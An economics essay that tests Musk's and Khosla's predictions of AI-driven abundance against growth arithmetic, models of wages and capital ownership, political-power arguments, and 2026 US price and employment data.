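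However, Khosla doesn't always think that politics can stop AI. In the 2025 slides he wrote that the actors' union and populists "can slow but not stop this". If so, politics would affect when abundance comes but not whether it does. A delay would be enough to make Musk's prediction wrong, because he named a year.

The distribution reading describes an almost opposite failure. Robots work, the warehouses are full and the owners are very rich, but people who have lost their wages can't pay even the low prices, so money matters to them more than ever. In the economics chapter, Khosla says the effect on inequality depends largely on whether elected officials tackle the "severe redistribution problem" that pure capitalism may create. One of his slides reads "AI makes post-scarcity possible; policy makes it fair". Khosla's *Refounding America*, in the technology news site The Information, argued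 that major technological revolutions should make a society renegotiate its basic economic contract. In Fortune, Lichtenberg's interpretation of the July post follows this side of Khosla's thinking.

The word "permits" fits the adoption reading better, but the distribution reading fits the prediction Khosla was modifying, Musk's claim that money won't matter. Money will matter to anyone who has too little of it, however much the robots produce. A failure of either adoption or distribution would make Musk wrong, so Khosla can consistently mean both.

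His remark about revoking capitalism also connects them. If people lose their jobs and get nothing in return, they have a reason to vote for bans on AI, and then there may be no abundance to share. Sharing the gains would be the way to get voters to accept AI. Khosla said in March that people need to see benefits from AI before the disruption comes, and proposed raising the minimum level of services that everyone receives.

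The timing makes that difficult. At a Stanford event, Khosla predicted five years of rising productivity and cost cutting, followed by a decade of deflation. Companies would presumably cut jobs during the first five years, so workers would have to judge AI after the layoffs but before most of the fall in prices. Acceptance of AI also might not depend on whether its gains are shared. Voters with a generous basic income might still ban AI doctors because they don't trust them, and voters who receive nothing might blame immigrants or foreign competitors instead of AI. Khosla is probably right that sharing the gains would make adoption easier, but he hasn't shown that it is either necessary or enough.

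### A million dollars a head

Khosla writes that AI could raise annual growth in American GDP from 2% to between 4% and 6%, or much higher. At 5% for 50 years, he calculates, GDP per person could reach about $1 million. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The growth formula is

final income = starting income × (1 + growth rate)^years

and 1.05^50 is about 11.5. His million therefore implies a starting point of about $87,000, which is close to American GDP per person in 2024. The table shows how many times its starting level income would reach at different rates.

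| Annual growth | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.69 |
| 4% | 1.48 | 2.67 | 7.11 |
| 5% | 1.63 | 3.39 | 11.5 |
| 6% | 1.79 | 4.29 | 18.4 |

The calculation is correct apart from one shortcut. Khosla applies the growth of total GDP to GDP per person, which works only if the population doesn't grow. With population growth of 0.5% a year, the result would be about $780,000.

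The essay Khosla linked to gives little support to the year 2036, unless growth is far above the 5% a year he uses. At that rate, GDP per person would be 11.5 times as large fifty years after the essay, in 2074. By coincidence, that is almost exactly the increase Musk had in mind when he told Beddoes that output might rise by a thousand percent. Ten years of 5% growth would take GDP per person from $87,000 to about $142,000, which would be remarkable for a rich country, but nobody would stop using money because of it. Khosla puts his utopia "perhaps 25 years ahead", or around 2049, when 5% growth would have made income 3.4 times as large.

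Khosla also writes that GDP might fall in this future. This can be consistent with a million dollars each, because nominal GDP can fall while real GDP rises. Nominal GDP is the number of dollars people spend on new goods and services, and it falls if prices drop faster than quantities rise. Real GDP corrects for changes in prices. In Khosla's example, shared driverless vehicles in cities could move more people for less money, so the car industry and nominal GDP would shrink even though people travelled more easily. The million makes sense as real GDP, in today's prices. Khosla doesn't say which kind he means, and in the summary he adds that GDP must still be a good measure.

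A million dollars per person is an average, which doesn't show who gets the money. The apparent draft also contains a mistake about distribution that Khosla had copied from his 2014 essay. He writes that productivity may raise average incomes while reducing both median incomes (the median is the income of the person in the middle) and the Gini coefficient, but his argument requires the Gini coefficient to rise. The coefficient measures inequality. It equals 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

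Suppose five people earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. The average and the median are both $60,000, and the Gini coefficient is 0.27. AI then changes their incomes to $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $90,000 and $320,000. The average rises to $100,000, the median falls to $40,000, and the Gini coefficient almost doubles to 0.53. The coefficient could fall if the poorest people caught up with the middle, but Khosla evidently didn't mean that, because he says in the next sentence that income disparity may widen. He doesn't make this mistake in the full text, where he asks whether disparity will increase and says that policy should make the median rise along with the average.

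### How far prices would have to fall

Khosla has made bolder claims about prices than about growth. According to Shontell (2026), in *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor*, he suspected in March 2026 that by 2040 an income of $30,000, "or maybe even $10,000", would buy much more than $100,000 does today. Two days later Lichtenberg reported only the $10,000 figure, without the hedge.

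For $10,000 to buy in 14 years what $100,000 buys now, prices must fall by about 15% a year. The $30,000 version requires a fall of about 8% a year, close to the 7.6% in the worked example of Musk's deflation. In a milder forecast, Khosla told Entrepreneur, a business magazine, that $10,000 in 2050 could buy what $50,000 buys today. That is a fall of about 6% a year over 25 years. After ten years, a $100 basket of goods would cost about $54 if prices fell 6% a year and $20 if they fell 15%.

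Khosla makes his own version of the claim in the essay, where he suspects that a person who earns $40,000 today will be able to buy substantially more than someone on $400,000 can now. He calls the $400,000 figure a guess. In the apparent draft it was $300,000, which came from his 2014 essay. There he calculated that a $40,000 income growing by 2% a year for a hundred years would reach almost $300,000, and added that falling prices would make it go further. When he reused the passage in 2024, he left out the century of income growth and wrote of a "consumer utopia" in 25 years or more. Most of the original gain came from higher incomes, but the 2024 text reads as if cheaper goods could produce nearly all of it.

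Khosla also borrowed his description of that utopia from Marc Andreessen, another Silicon Valley investor. In a thought experiment that Khosla quoted in 2014, Andreessen imagined machines delivering housing, energy, health care, food and transport to everyone for free. Khosla repeats much of it in the 2024 essay without naming Andreessen, but he changes "free" to "near-free" and treats it as something that could happen.

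Khosla expects prices to fall because labour will become free. He told Shontell that labour accounts for $15 trillion of American GDP and will mostly go away. GDP is about $30 trillion, so labour is roughly half of it. If all labour became free and companies passed the whole saving on to customers, today's goods would cost about half as much, and an income of $50,000 would buy what $100,000 buys now. For $10,000 to buy that much, the rest of the cost, which includes profits and payments for land, machines and patents, would have to fall by 80%.

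Khosla has a partial answer. He expects robots and AI to lower the cost of building machines, fusion to make energy cheap, and AI to find copper and lithium faster than people use them up. These changes would reduce the other half of the cost, but they require several more technologies to succeed by 2040 and would do little to lower the price of land. A tenfold fall in the price of medical advice is much easier to believe than a tenfold fall in the cost of living, which for most households includes a large housing payment.

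Companies might also keep the saving. If a few of them controlled the best AI, they could stop paying wages without cutting prices, and the $15 trillion would become profit. Khosla expects competition to prevent this because expertise would be available to everyone. That is plausible for accountancy, where a new firm would need little more than software, but less so for businesses that need scarce land, large factories or a dominant network of users.

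### When falling prices do harm

Deflation has a bad reputation because it often comes with a slump. Customers spend less, so companies cut prices and then wages, and customers spend less again. American consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, during the worst years of the Great Depression. But prices can also fall because goods have become cheaper to make, as happened with computers, which leaves buyers better off.

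Khosla expects AI to cause the harmless kind of deflation, in which people consume more even if they spend fewer dollars. He thinks economists are wrong to treat falling prices as a bad sign in themselves. In the full text, he makes this conditional on governments adopting something like a UBI, but the same passage in the apparent draft omits the condition. It is essential because AI would lower costs largely by removing wages, which most customers live on. If prices fell by half and a family's income fell by 80%, the family could buy only 40% of what it bought before.

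Citrini Research, which publishes a popular finance newsletter, described what might happen without such a condition. In February 2026 it imagined a "deflationary spiral" in which AI replaces workers and spending collapses because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". In its scenario for 2028, American unemployment reaches 10.2% and share prices fall 38% from their peak. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that big gains in productivity have historically raised output and real incomes, as Lichtenberg reports. Citrini presented its scenario as a thought exercise, so it isn't evidence that a slump will come. The scenario shares Khosla's assumption that a great deal of wage income will disappear. The main difference is that in Khosla's utopia the government replaces that income.

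Khosla doubts that central banks could do much about deflation on this scale, because they have learned to manage small changes and people respond differently to large ones. He may be right that interest rates would do little, but sending new money straight to households, as in Musk's plan, could probably still keep prices from falling. People would then benefit through higher incomes instead of lower prices.

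That would also protect people with debts, whom Khosla doesn't discuss. A family living on $10,000 a year might eat well and see an excellent AI doctor, but repaying a $300,000 mortgage would take all its income for 30 years, even without interest.

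## Economic models of wages, ownership and political power

Musk and Khosla both expect most wage income to disappear. Economists have modeled when this might happen, and several of their models limit a person's pay to the cost of having a machine do the same work. If a machine can do the work for $2 an hour, a worker who used to earn $30 an hour, or $60,000 for a year of 2,000 hours, would earn at most $2 an hour, or $4,000 a year.

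Whether she is poorer depends on prices. In the earlier example, after prices fell by 95%, a household needed $1,800 a year for everything except its location. She could pay for that and have $2,200 left for a location that used to cost $24,000. She would break even only if the cost of her location fell by about 91%, which might happen in a remote village but is very unlikely in London.

### What sets the ceiling

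The $2 depends on what else the machine could be doing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works this out for a whole economy. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that people know how to do every kind of economically useful work with computers. He also assumes that the supply of computing power, or compute, grows without limit. He counts the energy that physical work needs as part of compute, and takes it that computers can control the necessary machines. The ceiling is then

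highest wage = compute needed to do the work × value of what a unit of compute could produce elsewhere

Suppose copying an hour of a nurse's work takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce $3 worth of goods. Replacing the nurse then costs $30 an hour, so she can charge up to $30. If copying an hour of a translator's work takes a tenth of a unit, the translator can charge up to 30 cents.

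In the model, an extra unit of compute becomes less valuable as compute accumulates, but its value levels off above zero because more compute can expand every essential kind of work at once. Wages therefore settle at a fixed quantity of goods while output keeps growing. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, and the output equation implies that wages keep rising as technology improves, though more slowly than output.

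Restrepo expects that machines will eventually do all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy and delivering goods. People may keep jobs in crafts, hospitality or live music, but only where they are cheaper than the compute that would replace them, and their pay might never rise.

The theory is least convincing where Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for any missing "human touch". He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked that touch. They probably wouldn't, but people who go to hear a human singer want a human, which no amount of compute can provide. If people spent more on such things as they got richer, the singer's pay could rise with their incomes.

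Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't lose, on the strong assumption that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If a tenth of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce as much there as they earned before AI. If they were earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise the country's total output, and a competitive economy would already have made it. The proof covers only the sum of wages, so translators' wages could still fall while nurses' wages rise. The assumption fails if the zone needs farmland, because it would have to outbid data centres and solar parks for it. Restrepo accepts this but replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, which would mainly benefit people who own land.

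How disruptive the change would be depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms replace people gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better programs, each new program can suddenly cut a profession's pay.

### Falling wages before full automation

Wages can also fall before machines are able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computation they need. In the model, machines can do every task below a limit that rises over time. A machine does as much of these tasks as a worker does, and only people can do the rest.

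Human labor stays scarce as long as there are enough machines to do the easy tasks. One machine per worker is enough if machines can do half of all tasks, but nine are needed if they can do 90%. With fewer machines, some people have to accept work that machines can also do, at a machine's pay, and competition for the other jobs lowers everyone else's wages to the same level.

At the start of the simulations, machines can do 61% of tasks and there are 4.6 of them per worker. If nobody built any more, the model's equations imply that wages would reach their lowest point, a little over a third of their starting level, once machines could do 82% of tasks. Building more machines delays that low point, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

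| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

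In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. Ten years at that rate would make it 5.2 times as large, less than half the elevenfold increase Musk mentioned to Beddoes.

Inputs in fixed supply, such as minerals and land, worsen the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh assign 10% of income to such inputs, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and workers stop being scarce after about 25 years. The fixed inputs lower the return on new machines, so investment does not keep up with automation.

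A society can hold wages up by reserving some jobs for people, such as the priests and judges Korinek and Suh mention. They find that slower automation can bring workers significant gains, though the economy gives up a growing share of output. So if Khosla's condition is read as being about adoption, and politics failed to meet it, people who live on wages might well be better off for a time.

### Who owns the machines

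Real households own very different amounts of capital, but Korinek and Suh's main model has a single typical household that does the work and owns the machines, so it gets richer even while wages collapse.

Suppose that 100 people each earn a wage of 1, which has reached its ceiling, while the output of the machines grows.

| Income of machine owners | Total wages | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
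| 10 | 100 | 110 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 1% |

Wages have not fallen, but the labour share is close to zero because income from the machines has grown. Average income in the last row is 101. If all 100 people own equal shares of the machines, each gets 101. If one person owns all the machines, that person gets 10,001 and the other 99 still get 1 each. GDP is the same in both cases.

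Going by Restrepo's own numbers, this would probably take many years. In his model, the labour share can't exceed the share of human brains in the world's total computing power. He estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and he uses a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as those computers. If the computers' power doubled every year, they would match the brains in 16 to 23 years, and the limit on the labour share would then be half. Better programs could shorten this a lot, since nobody knows how much computation is needed to do a brain's work.

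*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why investment by the rich hasn't had this effect before. The rich can keep buying hammers, but hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, and the workers become more valuable. Investment has therefore tended to raise wages, but it no longer does so once robots can use the hammers.

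About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country, and Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would gain little value from automation. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Most young AI companies are privately held, and small savers can't invest in them. Trammell and Patel suggest that if nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for incomes might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

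We can't tell from a high coefficient whether the poorest can afford more than before. In the table, the 99 people without machines are as well off in the last row as in the first. If cheap machines also lowered prices, these people would be better off, however large the gap between them and the owner.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, picks out two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay, that the labour share will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns. A state could also buy shares, as Norway has done with its oil money. Trammell and Patel themselves consider making the rich spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year.

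### Tasks that hold everything else back

The labour share goes to zero only if machines eventually do every essential task. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study the transition to that point and call the tasks that machines can't yet do "weak links". A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still needs somebody to turn patients over in bed, so it can't treat many more patients without more nurses.

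They ask how much GDP would grow if machines did some tasks in infinite quantity while everything else stayed the same:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worth nothing without matching right ones. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. The table uses two values of s: a third, Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work, and 95%.

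| σ | A third of GDP | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite free machine work in 95% of the economy would still fall far short of Musk's elevenfold increase, but at 0.5 the increase would be well above elevenfold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a later article by Jones, also gives a gain of 19%, but for AI replacing half of all inputs. The formula produces that result if σ is 0.2.

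Much depends on how easily capital can substitute for labour, and the evidence on this comes from older machines. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the United States, but they expect good enough AI to become a close substitute.

The formula also leaves out retraining. Office workers who lost their jobs to free AI could become nurses, which would relieve the shortage of nurses and raise output further, so the 19% is better read as an early effect than as a final one.

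Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines also help to produce new ideas, which lead to better machines. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income per person would roughly double in the ten years to 2036.

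The 3.6-point figure is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past, and they themselves call the measurement "heroic". The figure is meant as a lower bound, but it drops to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, thinks even the fast version is too slow. He predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Ten years of 30% annual growth, starting now, would make output almost 14 times as large, so Musk's number would require growth close to that rate.

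Jones and Tonetti find that, in the very long run, the labour share could end up almost anywhere between zero and 100%. If machines take over every task by some date, it falls to zero and growth explodes. If people always have to do a few tasks, it rises to 100%, because machine-made output becomes so plentiful that it sells for almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing those tasks. If the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, the labour share can stay at a little under two thirds.

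Computers have already behaved a bit like the second case. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. But AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend far more on housing, transport or restaurant meals than on computers and software.

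Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are often hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's theory and gets a milder result. If physical work always receives, say, 30% of spending, and machines can't do at least one essential part of it, workers keep 30% of national income however cheap thinking becomes. This is why humanoid robots matter so much to Musk's argument. Without them, his AI would make office work nearly free but leave plumbers and nurses in a strong position.

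In the slower simulation, the three long-run paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we can't infer from today's labour share which one the economy is on. The difference shows up sooner in individual jobs. The slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) use radiologists as the hopeful example and Uber drivers as the unhappy one. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because they do much more than read scans. Uber drivers are more exposed because a self-driving car does nearly their whole job.

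### Ghost GDP

All these models assume that people spend or invest whatever income the economy produces, so they can't show whether automation might cause a slump like the one Citrini Research imagined in its scenario for 2028. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote the scenario with the entrepreneur Alap Shah. Brady (2026) sums up its premise as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand".

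*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a mechanism in which companies lay off office workers to raise profits and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more. The dismissed workers had good salaries and good credit, but some stop paying their mortgages, in a mortgage market worth $13 trillion. Output keeps rising, but Citrini calls it "ghost GDP" because it benefits the owners of compute and never circulates among ordinary consumers.

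Citadel Securities replied that this could happen only if labour income collapsed completely and the owners of capital spent nothing. Those conditions are too strict. Suppose workers lose $100 of wages, of which they used to spend $95, and the owners gain that $100. If the owners spend $30 on themselves and $50 on new data centres, total spending falls by $15. A shortfall like this is enough to cause a recession, and mortgage defaults could make it worse by damaging banks.

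The example also shows where Citrini's story is weak. Companies in it spend their savings on AI, and that money pays for chips, buildings and power lines. As long as the building boom lasts, it replaces much of the lost consumption. A slump would happen only if owners saved a large part of their gains without investing them, workers lost their jobs faster than they could find others, and the government didn't make up for the lost spending. The obvious way for a government to do that is to send out cheques, which both Musk and Khosla favour.

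Citadel argued more convincingly that if companies everywhere rushed to replace their staff, they would need vastly more compute, which would raise its price. Firms would then keep workers who cost less than the machines that could replace them. This is Restrepo's ceiling again, and it would slow layoffs as long as compute was scarce. Citadel also pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is evidence against Citrini's claim that such jobs were already collapsing, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

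A long period of wage stagnation seems more likely than a crash. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the "Engels' pause" after Karl Marx's collaborator, and he told the Financial Times that he thinks Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s. In a long pause, voters would live through decades of growth that did little for their wages, and Khosla expects them to react.

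### Whether voters keep their power

Khosla thinks democracies can always make owners share, because capitalism exists by democracy's permission. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments have looked after people partly because they needed them. A state funded by income tax has a financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals, since educated, healthy people earn more and pay more tax. If the revenue comes from AI instead, spending on people no longer brings a return.

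They compare this with rentier states, which get their revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. Oil needs few workers, many of them foreign, so the government can be rich while most people are poor. Such states tend to do worse at raising ordinary living standards than states with more varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. An oil state still needs soldiers, teachers and clerks, but AI could replace them too.

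Trammell and Patel mention a related theory by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. A strike hurts an employer because production stops, but if machines keep producing, it hurts only the strikers. Robots could also put down a revolt when human soldiers might refuse to fire on the rebels.

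In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy and the state because everyone follows ordinary incentives, even if there is no coup, hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. A ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better, and a party might rely on AI companies for money because voters have none to give. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Khosla fears that voters will interrupt that progress, and people who see their influence shrinking could do so while their votes still count.

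The comparison with oil states is useful but inconclusive, because some countries with oil or minerals avoid the trap. Clase reports on a Princeton-led study of when the curse occurs and whether countries can avoid it. Norway was a democracy with working courts before it found oil, and it still is. The United States would also start with elections and courts, so Norway is a better comparison for it than a dictatorship that found oil. But the Norwegian state owns much of the country's oil industry, whereas private companies own American AI. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have good reason to listen to them.

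The Gulf monarchies give their citizens subsidies and public jobs but little say in government. A state that no longer needed its people might share abundance with them in the same way, as a favour that its ruler could withdraw.

However, people who lose their jobs can still vote. Pensioners are probably the best evidence that voters without jobs keep political influence. Most do no paid work, and they pay less tax than they did when they worked, yet parties in rich democracies compete for their votes and rarely dare to cut their pensions. The parallel isn't perfect, because workers support pensions partly because they hope to draw one themselves.

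Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Like Khosla, they think high taxes would do less harm once people's work mattered less, and they add that voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They answer the point about strikes by saying that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which AI may spread widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. A government frightened by this threat might respond with surveillance instead of a basic income.

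Jones adds that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount to redistribute. How easy redistribution would be depends on growth. Paying every American half of 2024's GDP per person, or about $43,500, would take 5% of GDP if output grew tenfold, but 42% if it grew by only 19%. With the slower growth, most people would probably still have jobs and need the payment less, but those who had lost theirs would be asking for help from people who didn't feel rich.

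If Drago and Laine are even partly right, timing matters more than Khosla allows. Workers would have the most leverage during the years of cost cutting that he expects first, while employers and the treasury still depended on them. Voters who waited for abundance before claiming a share would be bargaining after their work had lost most of its value. Shares people already owned would also be harder to take away than a payment parliament had to approve every year.

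Investors can also respond to a tax by investing in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, the capital there doubles in about a decade at a return of 5% a year. At 100%, which they consider possible when robots build robots, it doubles in less than a year. A government acting alone might therefore have less than a year to tax the machines before most of them are abroad.

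People in countries with few machines have the least to gain from Khosla's premise. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and employing cheap labour to use it, and Trammell and Patel expect that to end once labour is no longer scarce anywhere. Voters in Kenya also have no say over how California taxes its AI companies.

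## Prices, jobs and robots as measured so far

American prices rose 3.7% in the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), which tracks the cost of what city households buy. They rose another 0.4% in October. That month has no annual rate because a government shutdown kept the Bureau from collecting prices in October 2025, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*. The Bureau's *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026) gives the five-year rise as 22%, which works out to about 4.1% a year.

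Much of the recent rise in prices came from the war with Iran, not AI. The war disrupted oil supplies, and energy prices went up by 20.4% in the year to September. Without food and energy, inflation was 2.6%, which is still far from deflation. Each year of ordinary inflation makes Musk's date harder to meet. In the earlier example, prices fell by 7.6% a year for ten years. If prices keep rising at 4.1% until late 2030, they would then have to fall by almost 15% a year to reach the same level in 2036.

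### What has become cheaper

The prices of housing, health care and education most need to fall if people are to live well on little money. All three rose in September. Shelter, which covers rents and an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, rose 0.3% in August and 0.4% in September, a pace of a little over 4% a year. Communication was one of the few large categories that got cheaper.

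Two months of data are weak evidence, but the longer trend is similar. Between 2000 and 2022, overall consumer prices rose by about three quarters, while the Bureau's index for hospital services roughly tripled and its index for college tuition more than doubled. The measured price of televisions fell by more than 90%, partly because statisticians count a better screen at the same price as a price cut.

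Television factories need fewer workers per set each year. Hospitals and universities mostly sell the time of trained people, whose pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Economists call the resulting rise in costs Baumol's cost disease, after the American economist William Baumol. Khosla expects AI to remove this kind of cost, so if he is right, medical bills and tuition should eventually fall as television prices have. Housing is a harder case because land makes up so much of its price.

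The cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is 13-fold a year. This figure comes from a study by the research group Epoch AI, summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and finds the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. Coarser evidence suggests that the decline goes back to 2021.

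In Roodman and Bye's main example, an OpenAI model of January 2025 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. The average decline of 13-fold a year comes to only about 47-fold in 18 months. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

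Commenting on the article, a reader named Nils Lehr objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Subsidies could keep prices well below costs, but they can't explain the trend. A company that starts selling at half its cost halves its price only once. For subsidies alone to produce a 13-fold fall every year, investors would have to cover a rapidly growing multiple of what customers pay.

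### Why cheap AI hasn't lowered the cost of living

For most businesses, AI is a small part of total costs. Suppose a law firm spends $100, including $1 on AI. If AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the firm saves 92 cents. An equally steep fall the next year saves it another 7 cents. The firm would then be spending less than a cent on AI, so its clients wouldn't notice any further fall in the price.

The firm saves a significant amount only when AI replaces something expensive, usually staff. Another reader, Mira, pointed out that a benchmark leaves out the retries, the checking and the person who signs off the result, and expected the cost of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly. If a contract takes 50 cents of AI and $200 of a lawyer's time, cheaper AI barely changes the bill. A better model might reduce it, because its work would need less checking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*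 reports that in November 2026 the group tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. This is the weak-link problem from the economic models, and it occurred in an organisation that knows AI unusually well.

Customers also tend to buy better AI rather than pay less for older models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in February 2023 and charged the same two years later for far better models. Businesses use more AI as well. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

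Even if AI had removed 5% of all labour costs over the past five years and companies had passed on the whole saving, prices would be only 2.5% lower than without AI, or about 0.5% a year, because labour accounts for about half of the economy. Nobody could detect that in a price index that moves by more than 0.5% in a month when petrol prices rise. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also aims for 2% inflation, and would probably respond to cheaper services by cutting interest rates until other prices rose. The absence of deflation is therefore weak evidence that AI has saved nothing, though it rules out savings anywhere near the size Musk has in mind.

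In early 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", naming employment, productivity and inflation (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today's 5-year-olds won't ever need to get*). That is no longer quite true of inflation, where AI's visible effect so far has been to raise prices. *Inflation worsened last month to 3.7% as midterm elections near* (PBS News, 2026) reports that investment in AI and data centres has pushed up the price of computer chips and of the consumer electronics that contain them.

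### Employment, pay and the labour share

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) takes this rate from a monthly survey of households and counts jobs in a separate survey of employers. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, after rising by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

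Unemployment can fall because people find work or because they stop looking. Over the year, the number of people with jobs hardly changed, while the labour force shrank by about a million. The share of adults who work or look for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If it had stayed at 62.5% and the additional people in the labour force had all been unemployed, the unemployment rate would now be about 5.1%. That is an upper limit, since many of them will have retired. The Bureau reports little net change in this share since January, and the number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one fell by 547,000 in November. If many workers had lost their jobs to AI and given up looking, that number would probably have risen.

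Low immigration is another likely cause of slow hiring. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that net immigration is close to zero, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. By most estimates, he said, the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough. The unemployment rate is therefore poor evidence for or against an effect of AI on jobs, because employers are hiring little while few new workers are available.

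Health care added about 30,000 jobs a month over the year before November, nearly half of all job growth. Financial companies, which do a lot of desk work, have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025. This pattern would fit AI replacing office workers but not nurses. However, an ageing population also needs more nurses, and banks cut staff for many reasons. A few employers have attributed job cuts to AI. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut 40% of its staff in February 2026 and said that AI had changed what it means to run a company.

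Average hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November, while prices rose 3.7% in the latest twelve months of data. The two periods don't match exactly, but an hour's pay probably buys slightly less than it did a year ago.

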